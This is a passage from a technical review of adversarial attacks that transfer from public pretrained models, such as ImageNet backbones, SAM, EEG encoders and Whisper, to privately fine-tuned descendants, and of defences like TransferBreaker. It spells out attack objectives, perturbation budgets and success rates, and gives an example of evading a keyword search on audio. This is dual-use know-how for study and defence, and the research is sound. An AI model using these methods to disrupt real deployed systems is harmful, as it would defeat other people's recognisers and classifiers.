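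*Two Sides of the Same Coin* reached the opposite conclusion about white-box attacks. In one of its tests, fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack from 50.9% to 85.0%. The disagreement is probably due to the different tasks. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* fine-tuned between datasets with the same classes, such as two sets of digits, and often had very few images for the new task. Zhang, Sang and colleagues moved from ImageNet to different tasks, and found that fragility tended to increase with the difference between the pretraining data and the new data. The type of attack can't explain the disagreement, because they also tried a single-step attack and still found that fine-tuned networks were usually more fragile.

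### Attacks that use only the backbone

In the largest study of targets with a known backbone, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones. Each backbone had been pretrained without human labels, for example by restoring the colours of grey images or recognising that two crops came from the same picture.

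They fine-tuned each backbone on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, pets and flowers in four ways, training either the whole network or only the new head, with a head of either one layer or three. This gives 16 classifiers per backbone, or 336 across all backbones. The other 16 probably belong to a separate experiment that repeated the training for one backbone.

Each classifier served as a target for surrogates built from the same backbone. There are 16 × 15 × 21 = 5,040 such pairs, so the study's figure of about 20,000 comparisons presumably includes several attacks per pair. Because every surrogate shared its target's backbone, the experiment can't show how much this sharing improved transfer.

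The simplest attack uses no surrogate classifier at all. It maximises

1 − cos(f(x), f(x + δ))

where f is the public backbone and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of features. The attack is projected gradient descent with this quantity in place of the loss. It has to start from a random point within the budget, because at the original image the two sets of features coincide and the gradient is zero.

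Arakelyan and colleagues compared the backbone-only attack with white-box attacks on the target and with the Square attack, which makes random changes to an image and uses the target's outputs to decide which to keep. The backbone-only attack was nearly as effective as the white-box attacks and much more effective than the Square attack. It also did better than attacks using nearly all the surrogate classifiers. On average, it changed the targets' output probabilities even more than the white-box attacks did, though a larger change in probabilities doesn't necessarily mean more errors.

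The comparison with the Square attack is unfair because Arakelyan and colleagues allowed it only ten queries per image, and they say themselves that query-based attacks generally need between 1,000 and 100,000. The result shows that knowing the backbone helps an attacker more than ten queries do. This is useful for judging an attacker who can make only a few queries to the target, but not one who can query it freely.

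The published transfer rates also count images that the target misclassified before the attack, so they don't measure only the attack's effect. Averaged over the 21 backbones, the rates are 63% on CIFAR-10, 80% on CIFAR-100, 47% on pets and 29% on flowers. Backbones pretrained to restore colours had the highest rates on the two CIFAR datasets, at 88% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and 98% to 99% on CIFAR-100. These are close to the 90% and 99% error rates of random guessing, so these classifiers may never have learned the tasks. The same backbones show no such pattern on flowers and pets.

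Arakelyan and colleagues tested which details of the target's training matter by using surrogates that differed from the target in one or more respects. They compared the transfer rate with the success of a white-box attack on the target. The gap was largest when the surrogate used a different tuning mode (training the whole network or only the head) and second largest when it used a different dataset. The number of layers in the head hardly mattered.

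These losses occur when an attacker guesses the tuning mode wrong. An attacker who doesn't know the mode would still guess right half the time, since there are only two. They could also attack surrogates of both kinds jointly, as the attackers of Google's Magika did with their substitutes.

How the target was fine-tuned affected attack success more than anything the attacker knew. Attacks from surrogates succeeded almost as often as white-box attacks when only the target's head had been trained. They did much worse when the whole network had been trained, and knowing more about the training barely helped. The backbone-only attack remained effective against both kinds of target.

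This seems to conflict with the results for Wang and colleagues' flower student model, which resisted most attacks after full fine-tuning. The different attacks may explain the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues tried to imitate particular images even when any wrong answer would do, while the backbone-only attack just moved the features away from their original values. This explanation is uncertain because the studies also used different backbones, budgets and ways of counting success.

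### Are the backbone's weights worth everything else?

Arakelyan and colleagues claim that having the backbone's weights is as useful to an attacker as knowing everything about the target except its weights. To test this, they trained two sets of classifiers from one ResNet-50 backbone. Each classifier had a counterpart in the other set that shared its dataset, tuning mode and head and differed only in batch size, the number of images used in each training step. They attacked each classifier in one set with adversarial examples made on its counterpart, then compared the results with those of an attack that used only the backbone. On average, the backbone-only attack was at least as successful.

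But the counterparts had started from the same backbone weights as their targets, so the attacker who supposedly lacked the weights had the backbone, along with every detail of the fine-tuning. The experiment therefore compares having the backbone alone with having the backbone plus everything else. It can't show how much the other information would help an attacker who didn't have the backbone.

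A fair test would need a surrogate built from a second backbone, pretrained separately with the same data and method and then fine-tuned exactly as the target was. If an attack using only the target's real backbone still worked as well as one using this surrogate, the claim would hold for that case.

The experiment suggests that an attacker who already has the backbone gains little by reproducing the target's fine-tuning, at least if they then attack the surrogate's final answers. Extra information can't make an attacker worse off, because they can always ignore it and use the backbone-only attack. So where the surrogate attack did worse than the backbone-only attack, attacking the surrogate's answers probably made poor use of that information. Attacking the surrogate's features, or its features and answers together, might have done better than either method.

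## Perturbations prepared before the downstream task is known

The attacks in the previous section began with an image that the target was about to see. An attacker can also compute a universal perturbation as soon as a company releases a base model, before anyone has decided what to fine-tune the model for. If this single pattern still works after fine-tuning, the attacker can add it to images sent to any model fine-tuned from that base.

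### Overloading the first layer

In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), Ban and Dong tested whether such patterns survive fine-tuning. They measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights in each layer of two ResNets and a vision transformer, and found that the early layers moved least. These layers detect edges and textures that appear in nearly all photographs, so they need little change for a new task. Fine-tuning should therefore weaken an attack on these layers less than an attack on later layers or on the base model's predictions.

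Their attack maximises

average of ‖f₁(x + δ)‖² over the pretraining images x

where f₁ is the output of the first layer and δ is the perturbation, the same for every image. This makes the first layer respond as strongly as possible to everything, which drowns out the responses that would identify a car or a cat. The attack needs no labels and no head, and unlike feature displacement it doesn't compare the altered image with the original. The perturbation budget was 0.05 on pixel values from 0 to 1, or about 13/255. In the strongest version, the perturbation also has to work on random noise images of varying brightness and contrast, so that it doesn't depend on the colours typical of ImageNet.

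The table gives the error rates of classifiers fine-tuned from the same ResNet-101. The ordinary universal attack targets the base model's predictions instead of its first layer.

| Dataset | No perturbation | Ordinary universal attack | First-layer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 9.4% | 36.6% | 95.0% |
| Cars | 10.2% | 48.7% | 94.2% |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 2.7% | 31.2% | 90.1% |
| Food | 12.1% | 60.8% | 78.3% |
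| CIFAR-100 | 15.2% | 52.4% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.6% | 8.5% | 11.4% |
| Average of all ten datasets | 12.7% | 43.9% | 72.2% |

The size of the perturbation can't explain these errors, because adding 0.05 to the pixel values left the average error rate at 13%. But the attack nearly failed on two datasets, and it isn't clear why. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten categories, so the task can't be the reason. CIFAR-10 has ten times as many labelled training images, which may have let fine-tuning change the model more, but CIFAR-100 has just as many and was still vulnerable.

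More fine-tuning doesn't necessarily help the defender either. After five passes through the STL-10 training data, one of Ban and Dong's models correctly classified 95.4% of clean images and 55.0% of perturbed ones. By the nineteenth pass, its accuracy on clean images had risen by 1.6 points, but its accuracy on perturbed images had fallen to 29.0%.

The first-layer attack was much weaker than the ordinary universal attack on the base model's own task, ImageNet. Its basic version produced an error rate of 37%, compared with 88% for the universal attack. After fine-tuning, the first-layer attack was stronger, with an average error rate of 67%, compared with 44%. Attackers who choose a method by testing it on the base model could therefore easily choose the one that works less well after fine-tuning.

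Ban and Dong explain the reversal by the cosine similarity between an attack's gradients on two different images. This was 0.61 for the first-layer attack and 0.002 for the ordinary one, so the first-layer attack pushes in much the same direction whatever the image, and should also do so on a new dataset. This explanation is plausible but weakly supported. Across the eight attacks they compared on the ResNet-101, the link between cosine and success disappears if their own attack is excluded. Among the other seven, the attack with the lowest cosine worked best on fine-tuned models. On the vision transformer, another attack had nearly the same cosine as theirs (0.13 against 0.14), but its average error rate was 53%, compared with 94% for theirs.

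The published rates are also somewhat optimistic. Ban and Dong saved each perturbation at four stages and reported the version that did best on the fine-tuned models. An attacker without access to those models couldn't tell which version that was.

### Full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning

Early layers are not always the best ones to attack, so *Downstream Transfer Attack* searches for the most vulnerable layers of a vision transformer separately for each image. The attacker therefore needs the image in advance, but knows nothing about the target's task, labels or training.

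A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a list of features called a token. The attack perturbs the image, within a budget of 10/255, to minimize the average cosine similarity between each token before and after the perturbation.

1. Attack the first layer for three steps, and stop if the average cosine falls below 0.25.
2. Otherwise, start again and attack all the layers from a third of the way up, jointly.
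3. Choose the four layers where the cosine fell furthest and make the final perturbation against those.

The best layers to attack depended on the pretraining. They were layers 1 to 3 in a model trained to reconstruct hidden patches (MAE), 7 to 9 in one trained without labels to produce similar features for different views of a picture (DINO), and 11 and 12 in one trained on labelled pictures (AugReg). Pretraining also affected how well Ban and Dong's first-layer attack worked. When the researchers reran it on fully fine-tuned models, the error rate was 95% for descendants of MAE but only 23% for DINO and 34% for AugReg. The vision transformer in Ban and Dong's study was an MAE model, which favoured their attack.

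The researchers then compared full fine-tuning with two parameter-efficient methods, LoRA and AdaptFormer. AdaptFormer adds small trainable modules beside some of the existing layers. The table gives error rates averaged over the three base models and ten datasets.

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 14.2% | 16.1% |
| Universal first-layer attack | 50.7% | 63.2% | 66.5% |
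| Downstream Transfer Attack | 93.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |

*Downstream Transfer Attack* concludes that parameter-efficient fine-tuning leaves models more vulnerable. The difference in the last row is only two points, and it comes almost entirely from DINO models on two datasets. On the house-number dataset, the error rate was 37% after full fine-tuning, 78% with LoRA and 90% with AdaptFormer. On the eight datasets other than house numbers and CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning made DINO less than one point safer than LoRA did.

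But error rates above 90% leave little room for a difference, so the universal attack is the better test. Under that attack, the error rate of LoRA models was 12.5 percentage points higher than that of fully fine-tuned ones, although both were equally accurate on clean images. The gap was almost 10 points in another test with an adversarially trained base model, where no attack raised the error rate close to 90%.

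This is probably because parameter-efficient methods keep the original weights and so change the features less. The researchers compared the features of the base and fine-tuned models and found them more alike after parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The features were also more alike for adversarial images than for clean ones, so fine-tuning seems to change how a model represents clean images more than how it responds to the perturbation.

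The choice of fine-tuning method therefore matters most against a weak attack. Switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning would give some protection against a universal perturbation, but hardly any against an attacker who computes a new perturbation for each image.

### Descendants of the Segment Anything Model

Most of the targets so far have been classifiers, but developers also fine-tune public backbones for other tasks. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines the objects in a picture. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked three models fine-tuned from SAM, which outline shadows, camouflaged objects, and organs in CT scans. Each model adapts SAM's image encoder with a parameter-efficient method and uses a new decoder to turn the encoder's features into outlines.

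An attacker who follows the base model's gradient will move in a somewhat wrong direction, because fine-tuning has changed the encoder. Xia and colleagues describe the error by treating the encoder as a chain of m modules. If L′ is the derivative of the loss and fᵢ′ the derivative of module i, the chain rule gives the base model's gradient as a product. Fine-tuning adds an unknown change hᵢ to each module, so the two gradients are

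base: L′ · f₁′ · f₂′ · … · fₘ′

target: L′ · (f₁′ + h₁′) · (f₂′ + h₂′) · … · (fₘ′ + hₘ′)

Small changes in many modules can therefore add up to a large difference in direction. The attacker can't calculate the changes, so Xia and colleagues stand in random noise for them. After some simplification, their attack maximises the length of

dₘ + (1/(m − 1)) × Σ εᵢdᵢ, summed over i from 1 to m − 1

where dᵢ is how far the perturbation has moved the features after module i, and εᵢ is random noise. Because the noise changes at every step, the perturbation can't rely on the exact path that a signal takes through the base model. The averaged Carlini–Wagner attack on deepfake detectors used a similar idea, but varied the image instead of the model.

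The simplification is loose, and fine-tuning doesn't change a network at random, so the evidence for the method is empirical. The full attack also starts from a universal perturbation that Xia and colleagues computed beforehand from 20,000 ordinary images. The perturbation budget was 10/255.

| Target and measure | No attack | Standard attack | With the noise term | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
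| Organs in CT scans: overlap with the true outlines | 81.9% | 40.8% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| Shadows: error rate | 1.4% | 4.3% | 8.1% | 12.5% |
| Camouflaged objects: similarity to the true outlines (0 to 1) | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The noise term made a large difference on CT scans and almost none on camouflaged objects, as expected if the term accounts for the gap between the two models' gradients. Camouflaged objects appear in ordinary photographs, but CT scans look very different from SAM's training pictures, so fine-tuning had to change the encoder's responses to them more. Xia and colleagues also found that the standard attack moved the features of CT scans and shadow pictures much less in the target model than in the base model, but moved those of camouflage pictures about equally in both.

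The shadow model was the hardest to disrupt. Its error rate was only 12.5% under the full attack, and 34% when that attack was combined with another published method. A perturbation can damage models with quite different tasks, but the damage varies a great deal between tasks, and an attacker who doesn't know the task can't predict how large it will be.

### Choosing the answer in advance

An attacker who doesn't know the target model's classes can specify the one they want with a picture instead of a name. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) choose a "threat image", such as a photograph of a sheep, and train a second network to produce perturbations that give any picture the same features as that photograph, and so the same answer from any head.

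Wang and colleagues' student–teacher attack used the same principle in 2018, although Lei and colleagues present theirs as the first targeted attack on pretrained encoders. The generator network is new. The attacker trains it once, on any images they have, and can then apply it to new images without further optimisation. It still makes a different perturbation for each image. When Lei and colleagues tried one fixed pattern instead, the average success rate over seven encoders dropped from nearly 100% to between 9% and 76%, depending on the dataset.

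The experiments used ten public ResNet-18 encoders, each pretrained on CIFAR-10 by a different method. The encoders were frozen and only new heads were trained. The table gives averages over the ten. The success rate is the share of all altered images that the target model assigned to the threat image's class, including the roughly 10% that already belonged to that class.

| Attacker's pictures | Target's task | Accuracy under attack | Targeted success |
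|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 14.9% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ten kinds of animal | 22.5% | 60.8% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 10.5% | 99.3% |
| STL-10 | Ten kinds of animal | 10.8% | 88.6% |
| Ten kinds of animal | CIFAR-10 | 10.7% | 99.4% |
| Ten kinds of animal | STL-10 | 13.7% | 95.4% |

*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports clean accuracies of 90% to 96% on CIFAR-10 and 78% to 85% on STL-10 for encoders made by the same ten methods and taken from the same public library. The attack therefore probably cut accuracy by around 80 points on CIFAR-10 and 70 on STL-10.

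The attack also worked after full fine-tuning, with average success ranging from 84% to 100% across six encoders fine-tuned for STL-10. By contrast, copying features almost never worked against Wang and colleagues' fully fine-tuned flower classifier. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 have almost the same ten categories, so an encoder hardly needs to change when moving from one to the other, and Lei and colleagues attribute their result to how little the encoder changed. A test on X-rays or flowers would better show how well fine-tuning can protect against this attack.

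### When a few labelled examples help

Sometimes an attacker can guess the task. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, study models that read electroencephalography (EEG), recordings of the brain's electrical activity taken from the scalp. Several groups have released encoders pretrained on large EEG collections, and others adapt them for private brain–computer interfaces, which let people control devices with brain activity. The attack is zero-query, meaning the attacker can't query the private model, but the attacker has the public encoder and a few labelled recordings for the same task.

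The attacker first averages the features of the labelled recordings in each class c to get a typical example, or prototype, p_c. The similarity of a new recording x to each class is then

s_c(x) = cos(z(x), p_c)

where z(x) is the recording's features after a rescaling described below. These similarities take the place of a classifier's scores. If y is the correct class, the attack takes one gradient step to increase

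−log(exp(s_y) / Σ exp(s_c)), with the sum over all classes

which pushes the recording away from its own prototype and towards the others.

The attack rescales the features because EEG recordings differ greatly between people and sessions, even when everyone is doing the same thing. A perturbation could move the features far in a direction that reflects only who is being recorded, and a well-trained head would ignore that change. The attack therefore shrinks the directions in which recordings of the same class vary most. The attacker has too few examples to measure this variation accurately, so the method also pulls each direction's estimated variance towards the average.

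Cong and colleagues tested the attack on three tasks and four public encoders, against targets that had either a new head or full fine-tuning. It transferred to these private models and consistently did better than attacks that only displaced the features. Arakelyan and colleagues had found nearly the opposite for images, where their backbone-only attack beat attacks made with almost all their surrogate classifiers. One possible reason is that Cong and colleagues used their labels to choose a direction in the encoder's own feature space, whereas each surrogate classifier had a trained head with its own peculiarities. EEG may also have more variation irrelevant to the task than images do, which would make it less efficient to only displace the features.

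### The same attacks with the wrong weights

None of these results measures how much the attacker gained from having the target's base model. A perturbation that disrupts one encoder's response to edges might disrupt almost any encoder's.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues tested this with AdvEncoder, an attack that trains a generator to produce one universal perturbation. The perturbation is meant to shift the pictures' features and change their fine texture, on which networks rely heavily. When the attacker used the target's own encoder and a budget of 10/255, the average success rate ranged from 61% to 88% across encoders. Some of these successes may be errors the classifiers would have made anyway. On STL-10, for example, attacks made with CIFAR-10 pictures had an average success rate of 57% against classifiers built on ImageNet encoders, but those classifiers got 36% of clean images wrong. If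 the 57% includes those mistakes, the perturbation added only about 21 points.

Universal perturbations made on one encoder also fooled traffic-sign classifiers built on other encoders, even when those encoders had learned from a different dataset or by a different method. Such perturbations can evidently exploit weaknesses that separately trained encoders share.

Two of the other studies report results both for the model used to make the perturbations and for other models. Lei and colleagues trained their generator on each of four encoders and attacked nine, including the one it was trained on. Their published averages include that matched case, so the table lists it separately. Xia and colleagues made perturbations on each of the three sizes of SAM and tested them on all three, without fine-tuning. The three sizes were trained on the same images but have separate weights.

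| Comparison | Same weights | Different weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues: targeted success (higher is worse for the target) | 100% | 73% |
| Xia and colleagues, standard attack: remaining overlap with the true outlines (lower is worse for the target) | 5% | 27% |
| Xia and colleagues, full attack: remaining overlap with the true outlines | 2% | 20% |

Most of the success in Lei and colleagues' experiment didn't depend on sharing weights. Sharing an architecture and training images seems to have been enough for an average success rate of 73%. Sharing weights added 27 points, but some of that gain may come from sharing the pretraining method, because the encoders with different weights were also pretrained by different methods. Testing a second encoder pretrained by the same method from another seed would separate the two effects, and training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 takes little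 compute.

Copying features works between separately trained encoders, even though Gupta and colleagues argued that such models can arrange their features quite differently. A rotation doesn't protect against this attack. If the first encoder gives the altered picture and the threat image the same features, φ(x + δ) = φ(t), then an encoder with rotated features Q⁻¹φ does too, because Q⁻¹φ(x + δ) = Q⁻¹φ(t). The attacker therefore doesn't need to know Q. A rotation does defeat an attacker who adds a fixed change to the features themselves.

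The 73% is an average over very uneven results. Perturbations made on an encoder pretrained with SimCLR succeeded 99.9% of the time on one pretrained with SwAV, but those made on SwAV succeeded only 3.6% of the time on one pretrained with VIbCReg. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because the encoders' pretraining images and the target's task both came from CIFAR-10. Knowing the right base model therefore helps an attacker more than the average 27-point gain suggests, because success becomes nearly certain instead of varying widely between encoders.

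Attacks on SAM always worked better when the perturbations were made on the same pretrained weights the target used, but the most similar model wasn't the best substitute. Perturbations made by the full attack on the smallest version left the middle version with an overlap of 9% and the largest with 15%. Those made on the middle version left the largest with 29%, a weaker result than the standard attack's 25%. The noise that helped so much against fine-tuned descendants doesn't reliably help against a model with separate weights.

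## Speech recognisers fine-tuned from Whisper and other public models

Speech recognition looked like an exception in the seed experiments because targeted attacks failed to transfer even between copies of one recogniser. In *The Faults in our ASRs*, they failed even when the copies had the same seed, but those copies shared no pretrained weights. Nafez and colleagues studied untargeted attacks on recognisers that do share pretrained weights with the attacker's model.

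For example, someone who wants to hide a recording from an organisation's keyword search might know that the organisation's private speech recogniser was fine-tuned from OpenAI's public model Whisper. They can download Whisper, alter the recording until Whisper transcribes it incorrectly, and submit the altered version.

### Measuring errors and noise

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate:

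(S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit on extra words. If a recogniser turns a five-word sentence into eight unrelated words, that counts as five wrong words and three extra words, so the word error rate is 160%.

Whisper predicts each word partly from the words it has already produced, so one mistake can lead to many more. In one of Nafez and colleagues' examples, the speaker says in Portuguese that a train arrived ten minutes late, but the transcript contains a credit to a group of volunteer subtitlers and a message thanking the audience for watching. A reader could not tell from such a transcript that it was wrong. The other recognisers in the study, wav2vec2 and MMS, produce an output for each short slice of sound.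 They tend to break words into misspelt fragments, which also count as extra words.

Nafez and colleagues limit the perturbation by its loudness relative to the speech. The signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB), is

10 × log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the noise)

They require a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB, so the speech must be about 500 times as powerful as the noise. They describe the result as a steady, faint hiss that a listener might notice in the pauses between words. The altered speech scored 0.97 out of 1 on an automatic measure of intelligibility.

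### Attacks made on the base model

The study fine-tuned each of four public recognisers separately on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, using about 30 hours of speech per language, which gave 12 private models. The recordings came from Common Voice, a public collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. The attack used 50 steps of projected gradient descent on the base model, with momentum, so each step also follows the directions of earlier steps. The table gives word error rates averaged over the three languages.

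| Public model | Fine-tuned model, clean speech | Fine-tuned model, under attack | Base model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Medium | 15.6% | 93.4% | 143.4% |
| Whisper Large V3 Turbo | 15.7% | 83.4% | 148.3% |
| wav2vec2 Large XLSR | 18.3% | 100.4% | 114.7% |
| MMS-1B | 15.9% | 93.1% | 137.4% |
| Average | 16.4% | 92.6% | 136.0% |

The damage looks less complete when measured in characters instead of words. The character error rate of the fine-tuned models rose from 4.3% to 48.3%. Many of the wrong words must therefore have been partly right, but the transcripts would still be useless for a keyword search.

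Nafez and colleagues describe the attack as nearly as strong as a white-box one, but they never ran a white-box attack on the undefended fine-tuned models. The closest available comparison is with the base models, on which the same perturbations are a white-box attack. The perturbations raised the character error rate by about 68 points on the base models and 44 on the fine-tuned models. If fine-tuned models are about as vulnerable as their bases, the attack lost roughly a third of its effect in transfer.

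Fine-tuning on more data barely reduced the models' vulnerability to attack. The researchers fine-tuned Whisper Medium and wav2vec2 on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. Accuracy on clean speech kept improving, but between 30 and 1,000 hours the word error rate under attack fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points, to about 82%. They conclude that the vulnerability is fundamental, which may be too strong, because both public models could already transcribe Polish and even 1,000 hours may not have changed them much. The study doesn't report how much the models' weights or features changed.

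### How much do the shared weights add?

Nafez and colleagues did not try perturbations made on an unrelated recogniser, so we can't tell from their 92.6% how much the attacker gains from having the right base model. An older study, *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, made a similar comparison for earlier recognisers. It tested how untargeted projected gradient descent attacks transferred between several English recognisers, with 100 steps and a limit of 25 dB. The recognisers' word error rates on clean speech were between 3% and 6%.

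| Surrogate and target | Word error rate under attack |
|---|---|
| Two recognisers with the same trained encoder | 121% |
| Two recognisers fine-tuned from one wav2vec2 base model | 80% and 84% |
| Small and large versions of wav2vec2, with separate weights | 37% and 46% |
| Recognisers with different architectures and separate weights | 14% and 34% |

All these models were trained on the same audiobook recordings, so shared data can't explain the differences between the rows. Architecture could explain some of them, since only the pairs with shared weights also have matching encoders (the part of a recogniser that turns sound into features).

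In the same study, the researchers also attacked the wav2vec2 base model, which had not been fine-tuned for transcription, using perturbations that displaced its features. At 30 dB, these perturbations raised the word error rates of its two fine-tuned descendants to 29% and 49%, while five other recognisers stayed below 8%. The researchers warned in 2022 about private recognisers fine-tuned from public models.

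Newer recognisers show a similar gap. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, trained a network to produce perturbations against wav2vec2 and tested them on two other models. On HuBERT, which has much the same architecture but separate weights, the word error rate rose from about 2% to 11%. On a small version of Whisper it rose by less than half a percentage point, even though the noise was five times as powerful as Nafez and colleagues allow. The attack covers only three seconds of each recording, which limits the possible damage, but Whisper usually transcribed even those seconds without a mistake.

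A stronger attack can transfer without shared weights. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) attacked wav2vec2 and HuBERT jointly for 10,000 steps and used a third model to choose the perturbation most likely to transfer. At 30 dB, the word error rate reached 100% on eight other recognisers that were pretrained on unlabelled speech, and 63% to 91% on four that were not.

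Nafez and colleagues' attack used one surrogate and 50 steps, which makes it much closer to the attacks in the table. Shared weights therefore probably account for most of the damage it did. But no published comparison tests this for models fine-tuned from Whisper, and an attacker who ran more steps on several public recognisers might do nearly as well without the one the target was fine-tuned from.

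### Training on the base model's perturbations

Nafez and colleagues' defence, TransferBreaker, is designed for an attacker who has the base model but not the fine-tuned one. Its first component adds perturbed recordings to the fine-tuning data, computing the perturbations against the frozen base model, as the attacker would. General adversarial training instead recomputes the perturbations against the model being trained, which trains the model to resist a white-box attacker.

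The first-order account of transfer shows why this should harm accuracy less. Let L be the private model's loss on a clean recording, g its gradient, and s the base model's gradient. If the overall length of the perturbation is limited to ε, the two kinds of training minimise approximately

general adversarial training: L + ε × ‖g‖

training against the base model: L + ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between g and s. General training has to shrink the whole gradient, which makes the model less sensitive to every small change in the sound, including changes that help it tell similar words apart. Training against the base model can succeed just by turning the gradient until it is at right angles to s. A ten-second recording has 160,000 dimensions at the usual sampling rate, and this removes the model's sensitivity along only one of them.

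In practice, the model must learn to ignore more than one direction per recording, because the gradient changes during a ten-step attack and the linear approximation isn't exact. The results are still consistent with the argument. The table shows averages over three languages and three of the public models, excluding Whisper Large V3 Turbo.

| Training | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, attack from the base model |
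|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.6% | 95.6% |
| General adversarial training | 21.2% | 42.6% |
| Training against the base model only | 18.9% | 27.3% |

Training against the base model was better on both measures. Under attack, the Polish Whisper model had an error rate of 22.4% after this training, compared with 44.0% after general adversarial training of the same length. Doubling the length of the general training lowered its error rate only to 41.5%, so too little training time was not the only problem.

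The idea predates its use in speech. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) trained image classifiers partly on perturbations made on fixed, pretrained models. This improved their resistance to transferred attacks but left them more vulnerable to single-step white-box ones. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed *PubDef* specifically to defend against attacks from public models. On ImageNet, their classifier kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack they tried, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model, and lost almost no accuracy on clean images. They tested attacks from 24 public models, whereas Nafez and colleagues tested only attacks from the target's own base model and from surrogates fine-tuned from it. A developer therefore can't assume that the defence from Nafez and colleagues also stops perturbations made on, say, a different size of Whisper.

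### Holding the features in place

The second component of TransferBreaker acts on the encoder's features. Let h_b(x) be the base model's features for clean speech x, and h_t(x + δ) the private model's features for the same speech with a perturbation δ. Training adds a penalty proportional to

‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖²

The difference inside the penalty is the sum of two changes:

[h_t(x + δ) − h_t(x)] + [h_t(x) − h_b(x)]

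The first bracket is the feature displacement that the perturbation causes in the private model. The second is how far fine-tuning has moved the features of clean speech. The penalty therefore discourages displacement by the perturbation but also keeps the private model close to its base.

Staying close to the attacker's base model needn't weaken the defence because, as with image backbones, the defence depends on how the features respond to the perturbation. Nafez and colleagues tested an alternative penalty that compares the perturbed features with the private model's own clean features. In four tests with Whisper Medium and wav2vec2, the average word error rate under attack was 28.9% with no penalty, 27.6% with the alternative and 25.9% with the penalty that uses the base model's features as the reference.

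### An attacker who copies the defence

An attacker who knows about the defence can take the same public model, apply the full defensive training procedure to it using their own recordings, and make the perturbations on the result. This works better than using the base model because the surrogate has learned to ignore the same perturbations as the target. An attack on it therefore finds weaknesses that the training failed to remove, and the target may well share them.

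The third component is meant to stop this attacker. It trains on perturbations that work on both the base model and the private model, computed in ten steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each model and scale the two gradients to the same size.
2. Average them. The base model's gradient has a weight of 95% in the first step, falling evenly to 50% in the last.
3. Move the perturbation in the averaged direction, with momentum, and cut it back to the budget.

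For each training example, a virtual coin toss decides whether to use this mixed perturbation or one made on the base model alone.

Nafez and colleagues tested the combinations on Polish and Portuguese with three public models. In their simulated attack, the surrogate was trained on audiobook recordings and the targets on Common Voice. The table gives average word error rates.

| Training of the target | Clean speech | Attack from the base model | Attack from a defended surrogate |
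|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.9% | 91.4% | not stated |
| General adversarial training | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| Base-model perturbations only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| The same, with the feature penalty | 15.2% | 21.2% | 56.0% |
| The same, with mixed perturbations but no penalty | 15.9% | 26.6% | 44.5% |
| All three components | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

Nearly all the protection against the original attacker comes from the base-model perturbations. Adding the feature penalty lowers the error rate by about another 2 points without raising it on clean speech. The mixed perturbations make the model worse against this attacker but lower the error rate under the surrogate attack by about 12 points. A developer who expects only attacks from the public model would do slightly better without them.

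Against the defended surrogate, the full method is only 2 points better than general adversarial training. Each figure comes from a single training run and the study gives no error bars, so that difference could be due to chance. The 14-point advantage against attacks from the base model is much more convincing, especially because the full method did better against those attacks in every combination of model and language.

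Across all 12 models, the full defence reduced the word error rate on adversarial examples made with the base model from 92.6% to 27.8%. The rate on clean speech rose from 16.4% to 18.9%, or about one extra error for every 40 words. Ordinary fine-tuning had lowered the clean-speech rate by about 8 points, so the defence lost nearly a third of that improvement. With the defence, one pass through 30 hours of Polish speech took 5.2 hours for Whisper Medium on a single consumer graphics card, compared with 2.9 hours for general adversarial training and 25 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning.

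### Closer surrogates

Nafez and colleagues also gave the attacker the target's own fine-tuning recordings. The surrogate then had the same base model, data and training procedure as the target, and differed only in its random seed. The table shows averages over four fully defended targets, built on Whisper Medium and wav2vec2 for Polish and Portuguese.

| Model used to make the perturbations | Word error rate of the target |
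|---|---|
| Public base model | 25.9% |
| Defended surrogate, trained on other recordings | 44.6% |
| Defended surrogate, trained on the target's recordings | 49.1% |
| The target itself (white-box) | 57.8% |

Having the target's fine-tuning recordings added only 4.5 points. Some of that gain may come from having the right kind of speech, since audiobooks differ from volunteers' recordings, so the exact recordings may add even less. Keeping the fine-tuning data secret gives little extra protection here once an attacker has the right base model and knows the training procedure.

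The secret seed gave about 9 points of protection against a single surrogate, but in the Magika attack extra substitutes removed most of the seed's protection. Nafez and colleagues attacked six versions of a surrogate jointly, which raised the error rate of defended models by about 2 points. But all six were checkpoints from one training run and probably shared many peculiarities. Surrogates trained from six different seeds would be a better test.

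### What the tests leave out

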